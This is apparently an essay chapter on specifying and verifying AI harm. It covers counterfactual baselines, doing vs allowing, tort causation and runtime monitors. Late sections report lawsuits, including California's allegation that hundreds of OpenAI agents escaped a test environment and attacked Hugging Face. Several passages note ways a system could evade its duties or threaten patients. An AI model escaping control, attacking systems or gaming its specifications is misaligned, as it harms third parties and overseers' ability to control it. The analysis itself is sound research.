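One remedy, from *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, is to fix the baseline by contract before anyone knows what an action will cost. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and for deleting a database table, it is to log the proposed change. The price of an action, called a toll, is

toll = ρ(loss after the action) − ρ(loss after the default).

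Here ρ is a measure of risk, and both losses are calculated from the current history. The contract therefore fixes the default action but not the situation in which it is evaluated. Suppose the default action is to ask a nurse to approve a dose. If waiting would endanger an addicted patient, the AI carer incurs no toll for giving the dose at once, even if it caused the addiction.

The toll on the first dose depends on what the contract assumes the carer will do afterwards. Suppose ρ is just the expected loss in points, and the default is to leave the patient to the nurses that day. If the contract assumes the carer will do nothing more, and one dose is enough to cause addiction, the toll is 60. If it assumes the carer will carry on with its plan, the patient will get the drug tomorrow anyway, so the toll on today's dose is close to zero.

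The proposal does prevent an operator from lowering its toll by splitting one large step into, say, sixty small ones that add the same exposure to risk. It groups actions within a boundary, such as everything of one kind that a company does in a certain period, and charges for their total exposure. But this doesn't automatically work when an operator spreads the actions over several sessions or proxy agents, so the contract would have to add up the actions of all agents under common control. The proposal's main guarantee is that, with high probability, the tolls stay within a budget. It does not guarantee that charging them leads to better outcomes.

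A hospital could go further and fix the baseline at 80 in the specification. The carer couldn't lower it, but it also wouldn't change with outside events. If an epidemic brought patients down to 60 even under the best nurses, a carer that kept them at 70 would count as harming them. A carer that kept patients at 80 would count as harmless even if a new treatment let nurses bring them to 95.

### No deployment, or what people are owed

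Comparing the outcome with non-deployment accounts for epidemics and new treatments. It also captures addictions, threats and second agents that leave people worse off, because none of them would exist if the hospital had never installed the carer. When used as a penalty, the comparison creates an incentive for offsetting. Its other main problem is that, as years pass and staff move on, it becomes harder to tell how the hospital would have run without the carer, or whether it would have bought another system. Keeping a few wards without the carer would provide a real comparison, but only for averages, and only if the carer had no influence on those wards.

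This baseline also doesn't protect benefits the system has added. Suppose a hospital has no nurses, and a patient whose welfare would be 40 without the carer is at 80 with it. The carer could let her fall to 41, or threaten to do so unless the ward obeyed, and she would still be better off than without it. Measuring harm against inaction at the latest step wouldn't help if she would return to 40 when the carer stopped.

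A rights-based baseline could protect her. If the hospital owes her care that keeps her at 80, then leaving her at 41 harms her, and the carer can't reduce what she is owed. But someone has to decide what people's rights include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* says a threat to break a contract would presumably count as a threat to violate someone's rights, but it is unclear whether a threat to break a promise would.

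Kiener reports that critics also call moral baselines circular. If coercion is wrong by definition, calling an act coercive can't explain why it is wrong. *Are Markets Coercive?* similarly objects that the libertarian view, on which voluntary exchange is by definition free of coercion, leaves the concept of coercion without evaluative force. Circularity matters less to a verifier, which only has to check a list of rights, not explain them. The greater danger is that the list is incomplete. In another of Nozick's examples, a drug dealer refuses to supply an addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. The customer has no right to the drug, so the dealer isn't threatening to take away anything the customer is owed, but the dealer's power over him is much like the carer's power over its patient.

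## Is failing to help a harm?

Under an inaction baseline, a system that never acts causes no harm. In the formula of Richens and colleagues, harm depends on how much better the default action would have turned out. If the default is to do nothing and the system does nothing, the actual and counterfactual outcomes are identical, so every difference in utility is zero. This holds in any domain, so an AI carer that watched its patient decline from 60 to 40 without acting would count as harmless.

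The verdict that failing to help is not a harm is reasonable for a DNA synthesizer that refuses every order, because its presence leaves nobody worse off. It is unreasonable for an idle carer that the hospital installed in place of nurses, because the nurses would have brought the patient to 80.

### The second half of Asimov's First Law

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to ...". According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, he introduced the law in a 1941 story and stated it formally in a 1942 story. A later version of the inaction clause covers humanity as a whole. Richens and colleagues find that version ambiguous because it could refer to harming people by inaction or to failing to benefit them.

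Weld and Etzioni (1994) made an early attempt to state the law mathematically in *The First Law of Robotics*. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they give the agent's planning program a constraint called "dont-disturb". Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ the state after its j-th action. The agent satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of the condition C that is true in W₀ is still true in every Wⱼ.

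For the disk, C could be that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape. If an action would delete an uncopied file, the planner has to archive the file first or find another plan. If it can do neither, it refuses the order. A weaker constraint, "restore", has to hold only at the end of the plan and gives way to direct orders. For instance, an agent may uncompress old mail to search it but should compress it again afterwards.

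An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. The constraint uses the earlier state as its baseline, but Weld and Etzioni assume that only the agent causes change, so the earlier state is also the result of inaction, and nobody needs rescuing.

"The First Law of Robotics" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) discusses the second clause of Asimov's law only as a possible extension. That clause forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The paper calls an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves, as a computer does in a small way when it asks whether you really want to delete all your files. A constraint could name the people whose actions it covers, such as the agent itself, one user or everyone. But the agent doesn't know what other users are trying to do, so it might tidy up while they are still working. It might also turn down useful work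 and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

### Doing and allowing

Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several attempts to explain the difference, including Philippa Foot's. Foot thinks of a harm as the end of a sequence of events. An agent does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, but only allows harm by removing a barrier to it or failing to stop it. Foot connects this distinction with rights, because she thinks people's right against interference is usually stronger than their right to aid.

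Warren Quinn says an agent does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. He makes an exception for a train passenger who could stop the train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it continue because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks this passenger kills the person, because the train is acting on his behalf. By the same reasoning, an owner who leaves a harmful AI system running because it is profitable would be doing harm.

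Quinn also defends the distinction by arguing that if others could destroy a person's body whenever they stood to gain more than the person would lose, the body would not really belong to that person. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't single out rights against interference, because giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also leave people some say over themselves. Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap by arguing that a person's body belongs to them only if others may not impose harm on it and the person is not always obliged to use it for others' benefit. Ownership therefore requires both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it.

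The second half of Woollard's argument may not apply to a machine. An AI carer probably has no life of its own that a duty to help would intrude on, although the duty could be expensive for its owner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm makes a similar point. Reasons based on the victim's status apply to machines as much as to people, but reasons based on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. If so, the case for allowing an AI system not to help is weaker than the case for allowing a person not to.

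Other philosophers doubt that the distinction matters. James Rachels compares Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds his cousin already unconscious under water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan rejects this inference, because a factor can make a difference in some pairs of cases and not in others. But he and Jonathan Bennett doubt that any account of doing and allowing could both fit our intuitions and show why the difference matters.

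Alan Donagan's account, one of those they criticize, is almost the same as the inaction baseline. Donagan asks what would have happened if the agent had abstained from intervening, perhaps by being asleep. If the harm would still have occurred, the agent only allowed it. Some people infer that the agent is then no more responsible than if he had never been there. Bennett calls this a muddle, since "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is very different from having had nothing to do with it. Similarly, the one-line proof about the idle carer establishes only that the carer made no difference compared with inaction, and leaves open whether it should have made one.

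Using the agent's absence as the baseline, instead of its inaction, changes some verdicts, but not always for the better. In Kagan's example, a king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. This test therefore counts the king as killing his brother, although he seems only to have let him die. The no-deployment baseline similarly counts a carer as harming patients if it replaces nurses and then does nothing. That verdict seems right, presumably because the hospital removed the nurses to make room for the carer.

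Bennett's test counts the ways the agent could have moved. If most of them would have avoided the harm, the agent does the harm. Otherwise, the agent allows it. Quinn objects with the example of Henry, who must move to stop dust from settling on a circuit and setting off a bomb that would kill someone. Almost any movement would save the victim, so Bennett's test implies that Henry kills by keeping still, which seems wrong. For a machine, the count would also depend on how its engineers had divided up its possible actions.

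Keeping still can do harm. Bennett imagines someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by not moving. But if a care robot has come to rest on a patient's oxygen tube, a stepwise inaction baseline assigns no harm to its staying there, because it compares staying with doing nothing, and here they are the same.

An agent's past actions also affect how its failures to help should be judged. Suppose someone has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. According to Jason Hanna, the poisoner must give the warning even if he could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. But he may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink. The duty to warn is therefore stronger than an ordinary duty to help but weaker than the duty not to kill. The agent that left the front door open is in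 a milder version of the same position, since it should go back and close the door before the vase breaks. A specification that followed Hanna's judgements would have to weigh a system's failure to undo its earlier actions separately from its other failures to help.

Giving more weight to doing harm can also favour inaction too strongly. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that anything we do may have terrible, unforeseeable effects in the distant future. If causing those effects is worse than allowing similar ones, we should apparently do as little as possible. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consider the reply that unforeseeable benefits are just as likely. Mogensen and MacAskill answer that doing good has no corresponding extra weight. Charlotte Unruh proposes giving extra weight to doing harm only when an action raises someone's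 risk, as judged beforehand. An impact penalty leads to the same inaction when every action changes the weather. Unruh's condition might help there too, if the system could estimate risks to particular people.

### Switching off a respirator

Removing a barrier to harm is an action, but it often seems like merely withdrawing help. Suppose a doctor unplugs a patient from a respirator to save five others with it. Many people would say that she lets the first patient die. But if a firefighter has put a net under someone jumping from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, the enemy surely kills the jumper.

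Quinn and Bennett classify both as doing harm. Samuel Rickless, following Foot, classifies both as allowing harm and thinks that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. Jeff McMahan treats them differently. In his view, removing protection only allows harm if the person removing it also provided it, and the protection either needs more from that person or is not yet working. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put such cases in a category between doing and allowing.

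With an inaction baseline, whether ending treatment counts as a harm can depend on how the equipment is designed. Imagine two ventilators that each keep a patient at 50, where the patient would drop to 0 without them. The first runs until the AI carer sends a command to stop. The second stops unless the carer renews its instruction every minute. The carer has to act to end treatment on the first, which counts as a harm of 50 under a stepwise inaction baseline. It can end treatment on the second by not renewing the instruction, which counts as no harm. McMahan's test is probably less sensitive to this difference, because a ventilator that uses the hospital's resources may not count as self-sustaining even if it needs no further commands.

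An engineer could ask ordinary people whether the carer killed the patient or let her die, but their answers might depend on whether they approved of the carer's behaviour. Experiments by Cushman and colleagues, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that moral judgements influence whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. A specification based on those classifications would then contain the moral judgements it was supposed to replace.

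### Batman's golf clubs

The problem arises even when nobody is in physical danger. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them for himself. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit Robin.

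Adding an action doesn't change this intuition. Suppose Batman takes a few practice swings, likes the clubs and keeps them for that reason. He would have given Robin the clubs if he hadn't taken the swings, but the swings still don't seem to harm Robin. An inaction baseline gives the intuitive answer in both versions, because Robin gets no clubs if Batman does nothing.

Richens and colleagues settle the case by choosing the default action. If Batman has no obligation to give Robin anything, the default is to give nothing, so the harm is zero. But if a customer has paid for clubs and the shop assistant doesn't hand them over, the default is to hand them over. If having the clubs has a utility of 1 and not having them has a utility of 0, the assistant causes a harm of 1.

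Beckers and colleagues allow an omission to be a cause, so Batman causes Robin to be without clubs by keeping them. To avoid calling this a harm, they set the default utility at the level of having no clubs, so Robin does not fall below it. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, before every season, the default is to have them, and Robin is harmed. In another of their examples, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The causal structure is the same in all these cases.

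The caddy's default came from Batman's own generosity. An AI system that regularly did people favours would similarly raise their default utility, and could then harm them by stopping. A manufacturer worried about liability might therefore prefer a system that never did favours, since it would have none to withdraw.

Richens and colleagues also describe a case that is harder for a default utility. Alice could give Bob her golf clubs but has no obligation to. Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a club, and Alice doesn't know this. Alice keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Bob. Let Bob's utility be 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if he has no clubs but keeps his money, and 1 if he has both. To count Eve's robbery as a harm, the default utility must be above 0. But then Alice also counts as harming Bob, because his utility is below the default and would have been 1 if she had given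 him the clubs. A default action avoids this because Alice and Eve can each have their own.

Philosophers who defend the comparative account are still working on the problem. Klocksiem returned to it in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), and *Doing Harm* raises three sets of problems for his solution.

### Doing nothing at highway speed

Inaction is a sensible default for a cleaning robot, which can just stop. Lindner and colleagues contrast this with driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. The stepwise inaction baseline is especially unsuitable there because each comparison begins with a moving car. A baseline of inaction from the start has the same problem if the system takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving.

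Suppose a passenger's welfare is 100 after a safe journey, 60 if the car scrapes a barrier, and 0 after a crash. If the controller did nothing, the car would crash, so scraping the barrier counts as a benefit of 60 compared with inaction, and a very poor driver could pass the test. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. The controller could hold the steering wheel at its last angle, let it go, or cut the engine, and the car would crash in a different place each time.

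Experts could write a safe default policy by hand, but Lindner and colleagues say this can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem, which researchers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks. One candidate is the manufacturer's standard that Beckers and colleagues describe. The car alerts the driver and, if he hasn't taken control within ten seconds, turns on its emergency lights, slows down and stops. This would be a good default on an empty road, but not when a stationary car is eight seconds ahead. A default that was safe in every situation would have to include much of what engineers know about good driving.

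### Help within ten seconds

A duty to help also has a different logical form from a prohibition. "Never give a banned drug" is a safety property, so a finite record is enough to establish a violation. "Eventually help" is a liveness property, meaning that any finite record can be extended to satisfy it, since the carer could still help a patient it has ignored so far.

Adding a deadline changes this, because if the carer must answer every call within ten seconds, an observer with a clock can tell when it has failed. The table applies the definitions in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* to a carer that runs indefinitely.

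| Requirement | Can a monitor detect a breach? | Can a monitor confirm success? | Does an idle carer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give a banned drug | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eventually help this patient | No | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every call | No | No | Only if nobody calls |
| Answer every call within ten seconds | Yes | No | Only if nobody calls |

A monitor cannot check the third requirement, because the record at any moment is compatible with both success and failure. A verifier can still prove before deployment that the carer meets such a requirement in a world model, since a proof covers whole traces. But if the model was wrong, nobody could tell from the carer's record that it had broken the rule. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) therefore gives a robot's duties specific time limits, such as how soon it must head for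 the charging station when its battery is low.

The fourth requirement is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, even though a carer can break it by doing nothing for ten seconds after a call. Engineers can therefore include a duty to act in a safety proof, as long as the trace records calls and the passing of time. The hospital has to choose the deadline and would probably base it on how quickly nurses respond, making ordinary practice a baseline again.

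A monitor can detect a breach without preventing it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that nothing can repair the violation of a safety property. If a nurse needs six seconds to reach the patient, a monitor meant to keep the ten-second promise must call the nurse within four seconds.

Researchers have already tried to verify that a robot fulfils a duty to rescue. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a robot that simulates the results of its possible actions and scores them for each person. A safe result scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it will get in someone's way to stop them from falling. In physical trials, other small robots stood in for the humans. The robot always saved the human when only one was in danger. When two were in danger, it saved at least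 one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

For the formal proof, Dennis and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The verifier proved that the robot always reached its own goal. It could not prove that the humans always stayed out of the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human in danger. The researchers then proved that the robot met a conditional duty to each human: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in.

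The condition makes the duty reasonable, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, but it also makes the guarantee depend on where the robot is. Dennis and colleagues expected that the robot would sometimes have to choose between the two humans, which would have broken the guarantee for one of them. It never had to, because its first move always took it to the far corner, near its goal. Whenever both humans were in danger, the hole then blocked its way to the second one, who sometimes fell in without the robot breaking the rule. A robot could avoid its duties by going to such a corner on purpose.

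## What if the harm would have happened anyway?

A doctor can neglect a duty to help and not be liable if help would have made no difference. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, an English case reported in 1969, three night watchmen came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty didn't examine them and told them, through a nurse, to go home and call their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found that the doctor had been negligent but that the hospital could not have given an antidote in time, so the widow's claim failed.

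English and American courts usually start with this but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's breach of duty. In a negligence case, the baseline is the defendant acting with reasonable care, rather than doing nothing or being absent. The judge compared the watchman's death with what would have happened if the doctor had examined him, as a careful doctor would have done.

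### Two fires

Suppose two railways each carelessly start a fire. The fires merge and destroy a house worth 100 to its owner, though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Without the first fire, the second would still have burned the house, so the first railway made a difference of 0. The same is true of the second railway. The owner has lost 100, but the two harms add up to 0. If only one railway had been careless, he could have recovered the whole loss.

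American courts faced such cases of overdetermination early in the twentieth century. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine may have merged with other fires before it reached the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's supreme court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in causing the damage. This rule, which became known as the substantial-factor test, lets the owner recover damages, but it has no criterion for what counts as substantial, so jurors can set their own threshold.

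The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize US common law, dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from its *Restatement Third* on physical and emotional harm (2010). The new version uses the but-for test, with an exception in section 27: when each of several acts alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause. *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927) had reached the same result in Wisconsin, where a railway's fire joined one of unknown origin. The court held the railway liable for all the damage. It suggested that it might have decided differently if the other fire had started naturally, but section 27 makes no such distinction.

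The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The first fire, the wind and the dry timber were together enough to burn the house, but the wind and timber would not have been enough without the fire. The first fire is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

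Wright's test also covers cases where no single contribution is sufficient. Suppose seven factories each release one unit of a pollutant into a river, and five units are enough to kill the fish. No factory is a but-for cause, and none could have killed the fish alone, but each belongs to a set of five that would not have killed them without it. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), which concerned businesses insured against local outbreaks of disease. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed its Covid restrictions even without the cases near any one business. The court compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough, and held that every case of the disease was a cause of the restrictions.

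### The fires and the drone in a causal model

The definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues gives a different answer about the fires. Let A and B be 1 if the first and second railway started a fire, and let H be 1 if the house burns, which happens when A or B is 1. Changing A to 0 leaves H at 1, even if B is held at its actual value of 1. H becomes 0 only if A and B both change to 0. The cause is therefore the pair of fires, and each fire is only part of it, so under this definition the two fires together harmed the owner but neither did by itself.

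Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions of causation let an analyst set B to 0 even though the second fire occurred, so each fire counted as a cause. Beckers and colleagues note that most of their paper would also work with other definitions of causation. A specification could keep their current definition and forbid a system from being even part of a cause of harm, which would agree with section 27 about the fires.

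This matters for verification when several systems can cause the same harm. Suppose two AI systems each order a lethal dose for a patient at the same moment. If their errors are independent, the world model also contains traces where only one of them errs, and the but-for test detects the harm on those traces. But if a hospital runs two copies of the same program on the same data, they may always err together. Each copy would then pass a but-for test in a world model that includes the other. To detect the harm, the verifier would have to treat both copies as one system and compare their joint behaviour with the baseline.

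Beckers and colleagues give an example in which a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Two camps are close together, one of civilian refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, and the drone can't tell for certain which is which. It bombs the refugees before the rebels can attack them. Beckers and colleagues say that intuitively the drone harmed the refugees, although the rebels would have killed them if it hadn't bombed them.

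Bombing the refugees does not count as harm under a plain counterfactual property, which requires that nobody end up worse off than if the drone had not fired. Let the refugees' utility be 1 if they live and 0 if they die. It is 0 whether or not the drone bombs them, so the requirement is met. If the rebels' attack were only 90 per cent likely, the expected loss from the bombing would be 0.1, so killing the refugees would count as a tenth as harmful as if they would certainly have lived.

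Beckers and colleagues analyze a case with the same causal structure, in which a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. If the drone case is modeled the same way, death by the bomb and death by the rebels are separate variables. The rebels did not actually kill anyone. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. With survival as the default utility, the drone harmed them. It also strictly harmed them, because holding fire would not have led to anything worse.

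| Test | Each of the two fires | The drone's bomb |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Actual causation, as used by Beckers and colleagues | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Cause | Cause |

Under Wright's test, the bomb is a cause because the bomb and the refugees' presence were together enough to kill them. The rebels' attack isn't a cause because it never happened, so it can't be part of any set of actual conditions.

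Comparing at every step, as with the two water tanks, would partly repair the counterfactual property. If the bomb falls at noon and the rebels would have attacked at one o'clock, the refugees are worse off for an hour. That hour violates a strict requirement, but a penalty proportional to the time lost would be tiny, and it would be zero if the bomb and the attack happened at the same time.

Courts sometimes accept a result of this kind when they calculate damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy fell from a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed an electric wire and died of the shock. The court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company owed damages for any suffering from the shock but not for the loss of his life.

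The answer can also depend on what the other threat was. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a careless driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot him in the same leg, which doctors had to amputate. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made the driver keep paying for the original disability. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), a man with a back injury from work later developed an unrelated spinal disease that would have disabled him anyway, and the Lords ended the employer's payments from that point. A causal model could have the same structure in both cases.

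### When nobody knows who did it

In the case of the two fires, the facts are clear but it is hard to say what counts as a cause. In other cases there is an ordinary but-for cause that nobody can identify. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet that could have come from either gun hit him in the eye. The victim could not show that either hunter was more likely than not to have fired it, so the court shifted the burden of proof and held each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet wasn't his.

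This works less well with two hundred possible defendants, as in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many pregnant women had taken DES, a drug linked to cancer in their daughters. By the time the daughters became ill, most could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. California's supreme court allowed them to sue makers of a substantial share of the drug, and made each company liable in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. Over many cases, a company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused, even though nobody knew which victims it had harmed. New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), where a company that had sold the drug for use in pregnancy had to pay its share even if it could prove that the victim's mother had taken another company's pills.

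Some courts have instead redefined the injury as the lost chance of a better outcome. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent. He would probably have died anyway, so an ordinary but-for claim would fail. The Washington Supreme Court allowed his family to sue over the lost chance. The House of Lords refused such a claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where the chance had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent.

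Among a hundred patients like Herskovits, 61 would die with a prompt diagnosis and 75 with a late one. If the delay never saves anyone, it kills 14 of them. But each of the 75 families would lose an ordinary claim, because there is an 81 per cent chance that their relative would have died anyway. A hospital could therefore delay every diagnosis and cause 14 more deaths per hundred patients without being liable for any of them. Treating the lost chance of survival as the injury prevents this, and a trial can measure that loss without showing which patients the delay killed.

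### Oil on the water

A but-for cause can also be too remote for liability. For example, a car accident would not have happened if the drivers had never been born. A separate requirement, called proximate cause, limits how far responsibility extends, and in practice it depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. In the Australian case *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding set the oil alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The trial judge had found that nobody could reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water, so the Privy Council, which heard the final appeal, held that the ship's operators were not liable for the fire.

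The *Restatement Third* favors testing whether the harm resulted from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, not because it was heavy, so he isn't liable for the injury.

Breach of duty is also a separate question, because a careful person can cause foreseeable harm. The rules for self-driving cars in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety mostly define what counts as a breach, so a car that obeys them can still be a but-for cause of a collision with a hard-braking car in front.

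| Case | Breach of duty | But-for cause | Foreseeable kind of harm | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchman sent home | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two careless fires | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oil in the harbour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Careful car behind a hard-braking one | No | Yes | Yes | No |

"The system never causes harm" could refer to any of the three middle columns or a combination of them, and a proof about one may establish nothing about another. For example, a manufacturer that has proved its carer never breaches a protocol has not shown that patients would have lived as long without the carer. The specification therefore has to state which relation between act and injury it excludes.

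### Chatbots and suicide

Lawsuits over chatbots now raise the same issues. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" and drew their son away from the people who could have supported him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

OpenAI's defence touches on all three legal questions. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the company's claim that Raine had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, which suggests that he might have died anyway. The company also says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, which bears on whether OpenAI was careless. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI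 attributes the harm in its filing to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other things. The claim that his use was unforeseeable bears on proximate cause, which depends on foreseeability.

Earlier risk factors don't settle whether the harm would have happened anyway. A chatbot may make the difference precisely because a person is vulnerable, and tort law generally doesn't excuse defendants because their victim was unusually vulnerable. The right comparison is also disputed. A court could ask what would have happened if Raine had never used ChatGPT, or if he had used a version with the safeguards that his parents say it lacked. Engineers could replay his messages to a safer model, but nobody could find out how he would have responded to its replies.

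By December 2026, 33 such suits were before one judge in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of them, the family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The last two allegations concern omissions, so they can't be assessed against a baseline in which the chatbot does nothing. The families claim strict product liability as well as negligence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exclude product liability. Under strict liability, the families wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove that a defect caused the deaths.

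### Hundreds of agents

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, after escaping from a flawed test environment. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

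Foreseeability could matter if OpenAI argued that the agents' unexpected conduct broke the causal chain. Courts sometimes excuse a defendant when someone else's independent act intervenes, but usually not when that act was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In its complaint, California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and traces the attack to OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That reply is closer to an appeal to ordinary practice and does not dispute causation.

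The number of agents makes overdetermination a practical concern. If half of them could have carried out the attack, no single agent was a but-for cause, just as no single person was needed to push the bus. Applying the but-for test to each agent separately would therefore show no harm. The result changes if the counterfactual removes the whole group or OpenAI's decision to run the test. A specification for a team of agents therefore has to apply to the team as well as to its members.

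California claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and unfair competition. It wants a judge to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up profits, but it is not asking for compensation for particular victims. California's courts require causation in public nuisance cases, but they use the substantial-factor test. Florida sued OpenAI in June over risks from ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), that suit includes claims for negligence and strict liability and asks for damages, so it will probably depend more on proving what caused particular injuries.

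### Europe's presumptions

The European Union made causation easier to prove in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers death, physical injury and medically recognized damage to psychological health. Its baseline is the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a product that falls short of that baseline is defective.

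Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if they prove the defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume the link. Suppose a patient dies of an overdose and her family proves that her AI carer's dosing software was defective. They would not also have to prove that the defect caused the overdose. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a nurse had given the dose by hand.

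Another presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely. The court must presume what the claimant could not prove, though the manufacturer can again rebut this. This presumption may be very useful to someone suing over an AI system that nobody can fully explain.

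The directive doesn't define a causal link and largely leaves the matter to national law. Its presumptions make up for missing evidence, but they don't help the owner of the house between two fires, who knows exactly what happened and needs a rule for deciding what counts as the cause.

### Deciding beforehand

A verifier already puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a system fails unless someone proves that it meets its specification. In *Summers v. Tice*, by contrast, the court shifted the burden only after the victim had shown that both hunters were careless. The European presumption of a causal link similarly applies once a defect has been proven. If a verifier assumes the worst about every unknown counterfactual, it rejects harmless treatments along with dangerous ones. It could instead assume the worst only when the AI carer departs from an approved protocol. This would avoid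 rejecting many good treatments, but the specification would then rely on ordinary practice to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt.

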